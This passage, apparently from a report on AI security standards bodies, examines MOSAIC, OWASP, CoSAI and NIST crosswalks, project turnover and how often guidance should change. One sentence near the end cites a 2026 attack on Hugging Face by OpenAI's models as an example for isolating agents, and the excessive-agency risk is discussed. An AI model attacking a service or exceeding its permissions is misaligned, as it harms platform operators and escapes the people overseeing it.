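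MOSAIC's *Roadmap* set 1 August as the target for a charter that the organisations themselves would agree to, in addition to "the personal commitments already made". The April agreement therefore depended on individuals, who might change jobs or fail to persuade their boards. Other work in progress included shared definitions, a template for describing each initiative, and agentic identity as the first joint topic, with NIST as convenor.

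By June MOSAIC had a website, a member list and a repository, OWASP's *MOSAIC*, which had no published releases. It's unclear whether the members finished the charter on time. Under the roadmap, new organisations would join once the group agreed on principles for growth. OpenSSF joined later in the year, so the members may at least have settled those principles.

Zenity's survey, which runs into August, is discouraging. It found no working group shared by the six Western efforts on agents and called for a lightweight body to track who was doing what. Its recommendations don't mention MOSAIC, although four of the six already belonged to it. Either the joint work on agent identity had produced little by then, or Zenity, which is active in both CoSAI and OWASP, hadn't noticed it. Zenity also doubted that a government should convene such work, because NIST's process is slow, but rival companies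 may trust NIST more because it sells no security products.

MOSAIC promises open membership, but it started with an invitation-only meeting. The meeting ran under Chatham House rules, which let participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Eight organisations can talk more frankly that way, and a public call might have led to a long argument about who should attend. But the founders also chose the first topics, and outsiders can't tell who argued for what.

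This matters little while MOSAIC only exchanges information, but it would matter more if eight organisations fixed a definition of "AI risk" that everyone else had to use. The repository partly makes up for it by linking to notes of the meeting and inviting non-members to join discussions. Membership is for "any mature initiative", however, so a hospital that has to use the guidance can comment but can't join as a hospital.

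### Crosswalks and OpenCRE

Bodies that won't merge their documents can connect them with a crosswalk, a table that maps the items of one framework to those of another. A bank that already follows NIST's controls could use one to see which OWASP risks it has dealt with. In September 2026, the OWASP GenAI Security Project announced the GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk to connect its guidance with security, risk and compliance frameworks.

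To make a mapping, someone splits an item into its parts, looks for a counterpart to each and records how well the two fit. A second person should then check the result. The consultancy dig8ital maps excessive agency to three NIST controls: least privilege, separation of duties and least functionality. One could pair them with OWASP's three causes like this:

| OWASP cause | NIST control | Fit |
|---|---|---|
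| Excessive permissions | Least privilege (AC-6) | Good, but AC-6 also covers employees and ordinary software |
| Excessive functionality | Least functionality (CM-7) | Good, but CM-7 covers whole systems as well as an agent's tools |
| Excessive autonomy | Separation of duties (AC-5) | Partial: dividing a task between two agents needn't involve a person |

Exact matches are rare because the documents have different purposes. OWASP describes risks in one kind of application, while NIST describes controls an organisation should apply everywhere. A company that fully applies AC-6 has dealt with excessive permissions, but fixing one agent's permissions doesn't satisfy AC-6. A crosswalk that only lists the two items side by side hides this difference, so an auditor could give credit for work nobody has done.

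Separate tables also multiply quickly, since connecting eight frameworks in pairs takes 28. OpenCRE, an open-source platform, links each framework to a shared set of topics, so eight frameworks need only eight sets of links. The AI Exchange used OpenCRE to build a taxonomy for MOSAIC, which was in beta at the launch.

A shared hub loses some precision. For example, OWASP's advice to remove unneeded tools and CoSAI's advice to let credentials expire could both link to "least privilege", and a reader might then assume that doing one takes care of the other.

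A mapping also goes out of date when either side changes. Excessive agency was LLM06 in the 2025 Top 10 but is LLM03 in the 2026 edition, where LLM06 is unbounded consumption, which can lead to huge computing bills. If an old entry maps LLM06 to least privilege, anyone reading it against the new list would wrongly conclude that least privilege prevents unbounded consumption. Each entry should therefore include the edition as well as the number.

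Names change for political reasons too. In October 2026, NIST renamed its project on controls for AI systems to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, because an executive order required agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". NIST did not change its earlier documents, so a crosswalk may need to include both names for the project.

CoSAI has automated some of the upkeep. Its Risk Map links to OWASP, NIST and other frameworks, and software checks the references, according to CoSAI's *Secure AI Tooling*. Such software can easily find a reference to an item that no longer exists. It is less likely to detect that LLM06 still exists but now refers to something else, so a person has to reread the mapping after each new edition.

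Whoever publishes a table mapping one framework to another has to track changes in both. With a hub, each body could update its own links whenever it changed its text. That seems better, because the people who made the change know what it means. Few volunteers enjoy this work, though, and a body gets little credit for helping readers find someone else's document.

### Do the bodies agree independently?

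When four bodies recommend the same control, their agreement is much stronger evidence that the control works if they decided independently. Suppose each has a 30% chance of recommending a useless control. All four would make that mistake less than 1% of the time if they decided independently, but 30% of the time if they all relied on the same expert.

The sponsor and leadership lists overlap a good deal. Zenity counted Google and Microsoft each in ten of its 18 initiatives, and Anthropic in eight. Palo Alto Networks sponsors the OWASP GenAI project, and CoSAI's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary with New Principles* (2025) lists it as a premier sponsor. OpenAI helped found CoSAI, and OpenAI's head of security endorses the Cloud Security Alliance's AI work on the alliance's website. Zenity has a vote on CoSAI's board and employs Kyriakos "Rock" Lambros, who is on OWASP's *Core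 Team Member* list.

Some individuals connect even more bodies. Omar Santos of Cisco co-chairs CoSAI's board, sits on the board of its host, OASIS, and chairs or co-chairs three other industry groups, according to CoSAI's *Leadership Team*. Van der Veer founded the AI Exchange, led MOSAIC's first meeting and co-edits the European security standard for the AI Act. If those three use the same definition of an attack, Van der Veer's involvement may well be the reason. OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance are also linked to CoSAI directly, through seats on its steering committee.

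Shared sponsors don't prove that the same people wrote the guidance. CoSAI's agent paper names 22 workstream leads, editors and contributors. Five work for IBM or Red Hat, which IBM owns, and none lists OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance or NIST as an employer. Some may volunteer elsewhere, but nothing in the list suggests that the same team wrote the other bodies' advice. The groups also differ in who takes part. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic stayed out of the Open Secure AI Alliance, and no single employer dominates the AI Exchange.

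Readers would learn little from agreement on least privilege, even if the contributors had never met, because security engineers have recommended it since the 1970s. They would learn more from agreement on newer advice, such as how long an agent's credentials should last or when a person must approve its actions. If the bodies listed each contributor's other memberships and recorded who disagreed, readers could tell whether four recommendations came from separate groups of experts or from the same group.

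## Why do some standards efforts last while others stall?

A standards effort is durable if its documents stay correct and in use after its founders leave. An organisation can survive without achieving this. OWASP was still active in 2008 and had already replaced its 2004 list of web risks, but the payment-card rules pointed merchants to the old list. A project can also continue outside the organisation that hosted it, as ZAP did after it left OWASP.

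### How often do projects lose their key people?

The best evidence on turnover comes from open-source software, because public records show who changed each file and when. Researchers use these records to calculate a project's "truck factor", the smallest number of people whose departure would leave it in serious trouble. A program identifies each file's main author from who created it and who changed it most, then looks for the smallest group who are the main authors of at least half the files. If one person was the main author of six of a guide's ten chapters, the guide's truck factor would be one.

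Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) found in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* that 57% of 1,932 popular projects had a truck factor of one, meaning they depended on a single person. Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024) repeated the study in *Myth* on a much larger and more ordinary set of projects and found worse results.

| | Avelino and colleagues | Nourry and colleagues |
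|---|---|---|
| Projects | 1,932, all very popular | 36,464, with at least 10 contributors each |
| Lost all their key developers at least once | 16% | 90% |
| Share of those that recovered | 41% | 27% |
| Age of the projects that recovered | Younger than the rest | Older than the rest |

Popularity probably explains part of the gap between 16% and 90%, but the definitions also differ. Avelino and colleagues counted a developer as gone only if the project kept changing for at least a year after that person's last contribution. This misses any project that stopped the day its only developer quit. Nourry and colleagues counted anyone silent for a year, which may include people who later came back. Nearly three-quarters of the affected projects in their data never recovered, although the paper's title calls the danger of losing core developers a myth.

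The two studies also reached different conclusions about whether age helps a project recover, so a young AI security group can't infer much from its age about its own chances. Both found that recovery usually depends on one person. In the smaller study, 86% of recoveries depended on a single new developer, and 64% of recoveries came within a year of the loss.

Avelino and colleagues also surveyed 33 of these rescuers. About half had stepped in because they used the software themselves, and 41% said friendly, active owners had helped. The most common obstacles were lack of time (26%) and lack of access to the project's main repository (19%). A project can easily prevent the access problem by giving administrator rights to at least two people with different employers. The survey left out people who tried to rescue a project and gave up, and they may have faced worse obstacles.

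Key people also take breaks. Nourry and colleagues cite an earlier study of 18 projects in which every core developer paused at least once and 45% stopped for a year or more. Those who left had a 35% to 55% chance of returning. People may leave because of burnout, a new job or a new child, and a volunteer who can step back for six months without losing a role seems more likely to come back. OASIS's rules let CoSAI's governing board adopt formal leaves of absence for its members.

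All of this evidence concerns code, and Avelino and colleagues deliberately excluded books, tutorials and lists. Abandoned documents may be less likely to find people to take them over, because a company can stop reading an outdated threat guide but has to repair or replace a broken program it relies on. A study of five industrial projects, also cited by Nourry and colleagues, found that people who worked mostly on documentation left sooner than those who worked on code. But a new editor can read a guide in a few days, while a large program may take months to understand.

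### What predicts success at Apache?

The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts hundreds of open-source projects, puts new ones through an incubator. Mentors teach each project to govern itself, and the foundation eventually graduates or retires it. In *Sustainability Forecasting for Apache Incubator Projects*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied 176 projects that graduated and 46 that retired. They recorded who answered whose emails and who worked on the same files for each month. They trained a neural network on four-fifths of the projects and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times with different splits.

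Eight months into a project, the model predicted its outcome with 93% accuracy. Always predicting graduation would have been 79% accurate, so the model made about a third as many errors. Projects did better when more people were active and more of them took part in email discussions. More programmers did not always help, and the most promising pattern was a small, focused group of programmers alongside a large group of people who talked to one another. Of the 21,328 participants, 85% joined discussions but never changed any code.

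That seems only partly encouraging for a body whose members mostly discuss and review text, because the researchers removed changes to text files, including Markdown, the format of many online guides. For a project that wrote only guidance, the model would count the emails and their senders but not the changes to the guidance itself.

A project can slump after a success. Activity in Commons RDF fell after a major release, its members argued about what to do next, and the number of active developers fell from 27 to four. The project recovered and graduated. A standards group could face the same risk after publishing a big document, when many contributors feel they have finished. It therefore makes sense to agree on the next task before publication.

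Graduation isn't proof of durability. Apache Software Foundation's *Apache Incubator Case Studies* (2025) describes several projects that graduated and later closed:

- MXNet, a machine-learning library with heavy backing from Amazon's cloud business, graduated in September 2022 and retired a year later. One company employed most of its active contributors.
- Trafodion, a database that HP donated, lasted less than four years after graduation because few new contributors arrived.
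- Mesos, which manages clusters of computers, lasted eight years and then lost out to a competitor, Kubernetes.

The foundation chose these cases to teach mentors, so they can't show how often a dominant employer causes a project to fail, but they do show that good procedures are not enough to sustain one. A closure isn't always a failure. Zipkin, a tool for tracing requests through software, left the incubator because the Apache way of working didn't suit it, and its developers continued working on it elsewhere.

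Applying Apache's lessons to other hosts is risky. Ashok, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Ecosystem Modeling of OSS Project Sustainability*, built similar models for Apache and two other foundations, Eclipse and OSGeo. The models worked well for the foundation they were trained on but much less well for the others. Missing data may partly explain this, since only 19 of Eclipse's 183 retired projects had usable records, compared with 142 of its 194 graduated projects. Even so, patterns that don't hold across software foundations are a weak basis for predictions about CoSAI.

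### Do standards consortia follow the same pattern?

Consortia leave fewer public traces than software projects, so studies of them are cruder. *Attributes and Dynamic Development Phases of Informal ICT Standards Consortia* (Pohlmann, 2010) followed 435 consortia from 1998 to 2009 and found that they appeared and disappeared in waves. During the dot-com boom, 123 new consortia appeared in about a year. After the crash, 107 disappeared, some through mergers. Another 133 appeared between October 2004 and July 2005.

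Most of the AI security bodies date from the current boom, so a fall in AI spending could close several at once, however good their documents are. But Pohlmann's explanations for such closures depend on timing, and he links the closure of 50 consortia in the year ending September 2007 to the American mortgage crisis, which had barely begun by then.

A standards consortium's survival seems to depend more on gaining new members than on its total membership. *Exploring standards consortium survival in high tech industries* (Kamps, de Vries and van de Kaa, 2017) found that consortia lasted longer when new strategic members kept arriving. It also found signs that fewer newcomers join when the existing members belong to many other consortia. This could become a problem in AI security, where Zenity counted Google and Microsoft in ten initiatives each.

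Basile's 2025 master's thesis, *Success in ICT Standards Development*, compared 92 consortia and found no significant link between how long a consortium lasted and its number of voting members or the range of industries they came from. Larger and more diverse consortia published less, perhaps because they found it harder to agree. With only 92 cases, the thesis could easily have missed a moderate effect on longevity. On this evidence, Meta's arrival at CoSAI in 2026 is a better sign than CoSAI's total of more than 40 partners.

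Departures from an alliance can spread among its members. Gerges-Yammine and Ter Wal (2023), in *Firm exit from open multiparty alliances*, tracked 1,960 firms in nine open alliances that developed mobile-phone technology between 2000 and 2012. Firms tended to leave after others in their own industry had left, but firms central to the sector's network of alliances were largely unaffected. The researchers favour the explanation that firms treat a competitor's exit as information about whether an alliance is worth the effort. Firms in one industry may also leave together because the same market change affects them all.

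A standards body that depends on one kind of sponsor is fragile. If three security vendors left CoSAI in the same month, the other vendors might question whether to keep paying dues, while a bank or a chipmaker would have less reason to leave. An open body is easy to join because members can easily leave, so it can't rely on long contracts to keep them and has to keep giving each kind of member a reason to stay.

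### Do the rules fit Ostrom's principles?

The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems without ruining them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she identified eight principles common to the arrangements that lasted: clear boundaries, rules that suit local conditions, participation in rule-making, monitoring, graduated penalties, easy ways to settle disputes, freedom from outside interference, and nested layers of organisation for larger systems.

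Unlike a fishery, which can fail through overuse, a shared document is in danger when too few people maintain it. Ostrom and her co-author Charlotte Hess called this "collective inaction". Boundaries should therefore make it clear who may change the text, but they don't need to keep readers out.

The table applies four of the principles to the written rules of the OWASP GenAI Security Project and to those OASIS Open sets for projects such as CoSAI.

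| Principle | OWASP GenAI Security Project | CoSAI, under OASIS's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Anyone may contribute; a defined group has binding votes | Only people who have signed the licence agreement may make substantive changes |
| Participation in rule-making | Everyone may discuss the rules; the board may change them alone | The OASIS board writes the rules, and changes apply to existing projects at once |
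| Monitoring | Initiative leaders report every two weeks, including at open meetings | Discussions and decisions are public, and nobody may delete a contribution |
| Conflict resolution | Initiative leader, then core team, then board | Anyone shut out of a meeting or decision may appeal to OASIS |

Both bodies do reasonably well on boundaries but are weakest on participation in rule-making, because most of the people who follow the rules can't vote on them. CoSAI's sponsors have some influence through their votes in OASIS, but contributors without a sponsor have none. These contributors have one useful protection, since OASIS can't alter a licence agreement they have already signed.

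OWASP's process for resolving conflicts is quick and cheap, as Ostrom recommended, but the board ultimately handles complaints about itself. OASIS has someone outside the project judge complaints, though mainly those about procedure.

A gap in monitoring matters more for durability. Both sets of rules help people check whether volunteers are working and following procedure, but neither requires anyone to check whether a published document is still correct.

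Good written rules may not be enough to make a standards body last. Yin, Chakraborti and colleagues (2022), in *Open Source Software Sustainability*, used Ostrom's ideas to study 253 Apache incubator projects. They trained a program to find sentences about rules in 1.2 million emails, such as a reminder that a vote would stay open for 72 hours. Projects that graduated had more of these sentences than projects that retired, but they also had more email in general, so the difference may only reflect how active they were. The program was also wrong on one in three of the sentences it flagged. The study gives good reason to expect that healthy projects discuss their rules, but little reason to think that adding rules would save a failing project.

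### What happens when a leader leaves?

The GenAI project staggers its board members' two-year terms. A board of six, for example, might fill three seats each year, so newcomers would always join people with at least a year's experience. This makes a sudden loss of knowledge less likely, but it doesn't ensure that anyone new takes over, because the rules don't limit the number of terms. The core team has no fixed term, only a preference for one year.

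Co-leaders help more if they work for different employers. If each of three leaders has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance that all three leave is 0.8%. If all three work for the same company, and it has a 10% chance of withdrawing from the project, the chance is at least 10%. The OWASP AI Exchange once depended on its founder for access to formal standards, but now lists three leaders from three organisations. Its credit list also names a former member of the leadership team, a former liaison to other institutes and someone who managed the community at the start, so the Exchange has survived several changes in its team. It has not yet replaced its founder, which would be harder.

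An employer can end someone's involvement without meaning to harm the project. If IBM moved its representative on CoSAI's board to another team, it could send a replacement, who would start with full voting rights even if the predecessor had lost them through absence. IBM would keep its seat, but the project might lose the predecessor's knowledge and relationships. An engineer who moved to a company that had never signed CoSAI's licence agreement could face a delay in contributing, because OASIS declines work done on a company's behalf until that company signs.

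OWASP lets project leaders keep their roles when they change jobs, but a new employer may not give them any time for the work. A leader whose time drops from eight hours a week to one can hold up an initiative while still appearing to run it. The core team can remove an initiative's leader by a two-thirds vote, but few volunteers will want to do that to a colleague who is just busy. It would be kinder to agree from the start on a deputy who takes over after, say, two months of missed reports.

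The GenAI project's board can retire an inactive initiative. The rules don't define "inactive" or specify what should happen to the initiative's published documents, so a reader could still download a guide that nobody maintains.

If a project's governing board has no chair for 180 days, OASIS may close the board, but the repository stays open and the maintainers keep their positions and can appoint others. Guidance from CoSAI, an OASIS project, could therefore stay up to date even if every sponsor left. However, only the governing board can approve an official release, so corrected text might sit in the repository for years while companies continued to use the last official version.

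### Two OWASP lists

OWASP's Machine Learning Security Top 10, which covers older attacks such as data poisoning and model theft, is reportedly a dormant draft. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, by contrast, has had new editions for 2025 and 2026. OWASP promoted the project behind it from an early-stage "lab" project to a flagship in 18 months.

Both lists had the OWASP name, the same host and a similar format, so those can't explain the difference. The list for language models had a much larger potential audience because so many companies were building chatbots. It also grew into a group of initiatives with two co-chairs and paying sponsors, which gave people several reasons to stay after the first edition. Volunteers who cared about the older attacks could write about them in the AI Exchange instead. The draft's change history could show when people stopped working on it, but it probably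 wouldn't show their reasons.

If the Exchange absorbed the work, little of value has been lost. Ashok and colleagues make a similar point about software projects, which may be retired because they have done their job or because something better has replaced them. The remaining problem is that a reader who finds the draft can't tell whether anyone still endorses it. Someone could fix this in ten minutes by adding a notice at the top with the date of the last review and a link to the newer guide.

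### How often should guidance change?

AI developers release new models every few months, and the uses of those models change nearly as quickly. In 2023 the typical product built on a language model was a chatbot. By March 2025 the GenAI project had published a guide to threats from AI agents, and by the summer of 2026 seven bodies were working on those threats. ISO/IEC 27090 took four years to write, and ISO normally reviews a standard about every five years. A standard on that schedule could miss a change as large as the move from chatbots to agents.

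Frequent revision creates extra work, mostly for adopters. With each new edition, a company has to work out what changed, retrain staff, and update its checklists and contracts. After the Top 10 was renumbered in 2026, adopters had to update references even to advice that hadn't changed. A security manager could reasonably complain that the team spends more time keeping up with the document than fixing its systems.

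The table shows the trade-off with invented numbers. It assumes that 2% of a guide's current advice goes out of date each month, that each new edition corrects all of it, and that an adopter spends 40 hours on each edition.

| Time between editions | Out of date just before the next edition | Adopter's hours per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6% | 160 |
| 1 year | 22% | 40 |
| 18 months | 30% | 27 |
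| 5 years | 70% | 8 |

A better compromise is to keep stable principles in the main guide and put material that changes often in an annex. "Give an agent only the access it needs" will probably still be good advice in ten years, but a list of current attack techniques may be out of date within a year. Suppose the group revises the whole guide every two years and the annex every three months, and an adopter needs five hours to check each new annex. The adopter would spend about 38 hours a year checking revisions, slightly less than with annual editions. If only material in the annex went out of date, at most 6% of the guide would be out of date at any time, instead of 22%.

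Authors can't always tell which advice will last, and they may be tempted to put anything controversial in the annex, where fewer people will review it. The annex is also likely to contain the specific tests auditors want, so a company that needs a certificate couldn't ignore its updates. Keeping the annex separate would still spare most readers from rereading the principles every year.

The AI Exchange has gone furthest towards small, frequent changes, since contributors can update its guide at any time. One has already added the 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models as an example in the section on isolating agents. Frequent updates suit an engineer who wants the best current advice, but not a lawyer who needs a contract to refer to a fixed text. Publishing dated snapshots as well, perhaps twice a year, would serve both.

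Expiry dates would deal with documents that nobody maintains, but they would be too harsh for finished guidance. IETF drafts expire after six months unless someone replaces them, so readers can easily recognise an abandoned one. If finished guidance expired the same way, good advice could lapse because a volunteer was on holiday, and companies whose contracts cited it would have a problem they didn't cause.

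It is safer to give each document a review date and name a person who must confirm by then that it is still correct. If the date passes without confirmation, a warning would appear automatically, but the document would remain available, as OASIS already requires for anything in its repositories. A year seems the longest sensible interval for a guide to AI agents, while a paper on general principles could go three years. If nobody will take responsibility for a document, the group also learns, with little effort, that it needs to find a new editor or retire the document.
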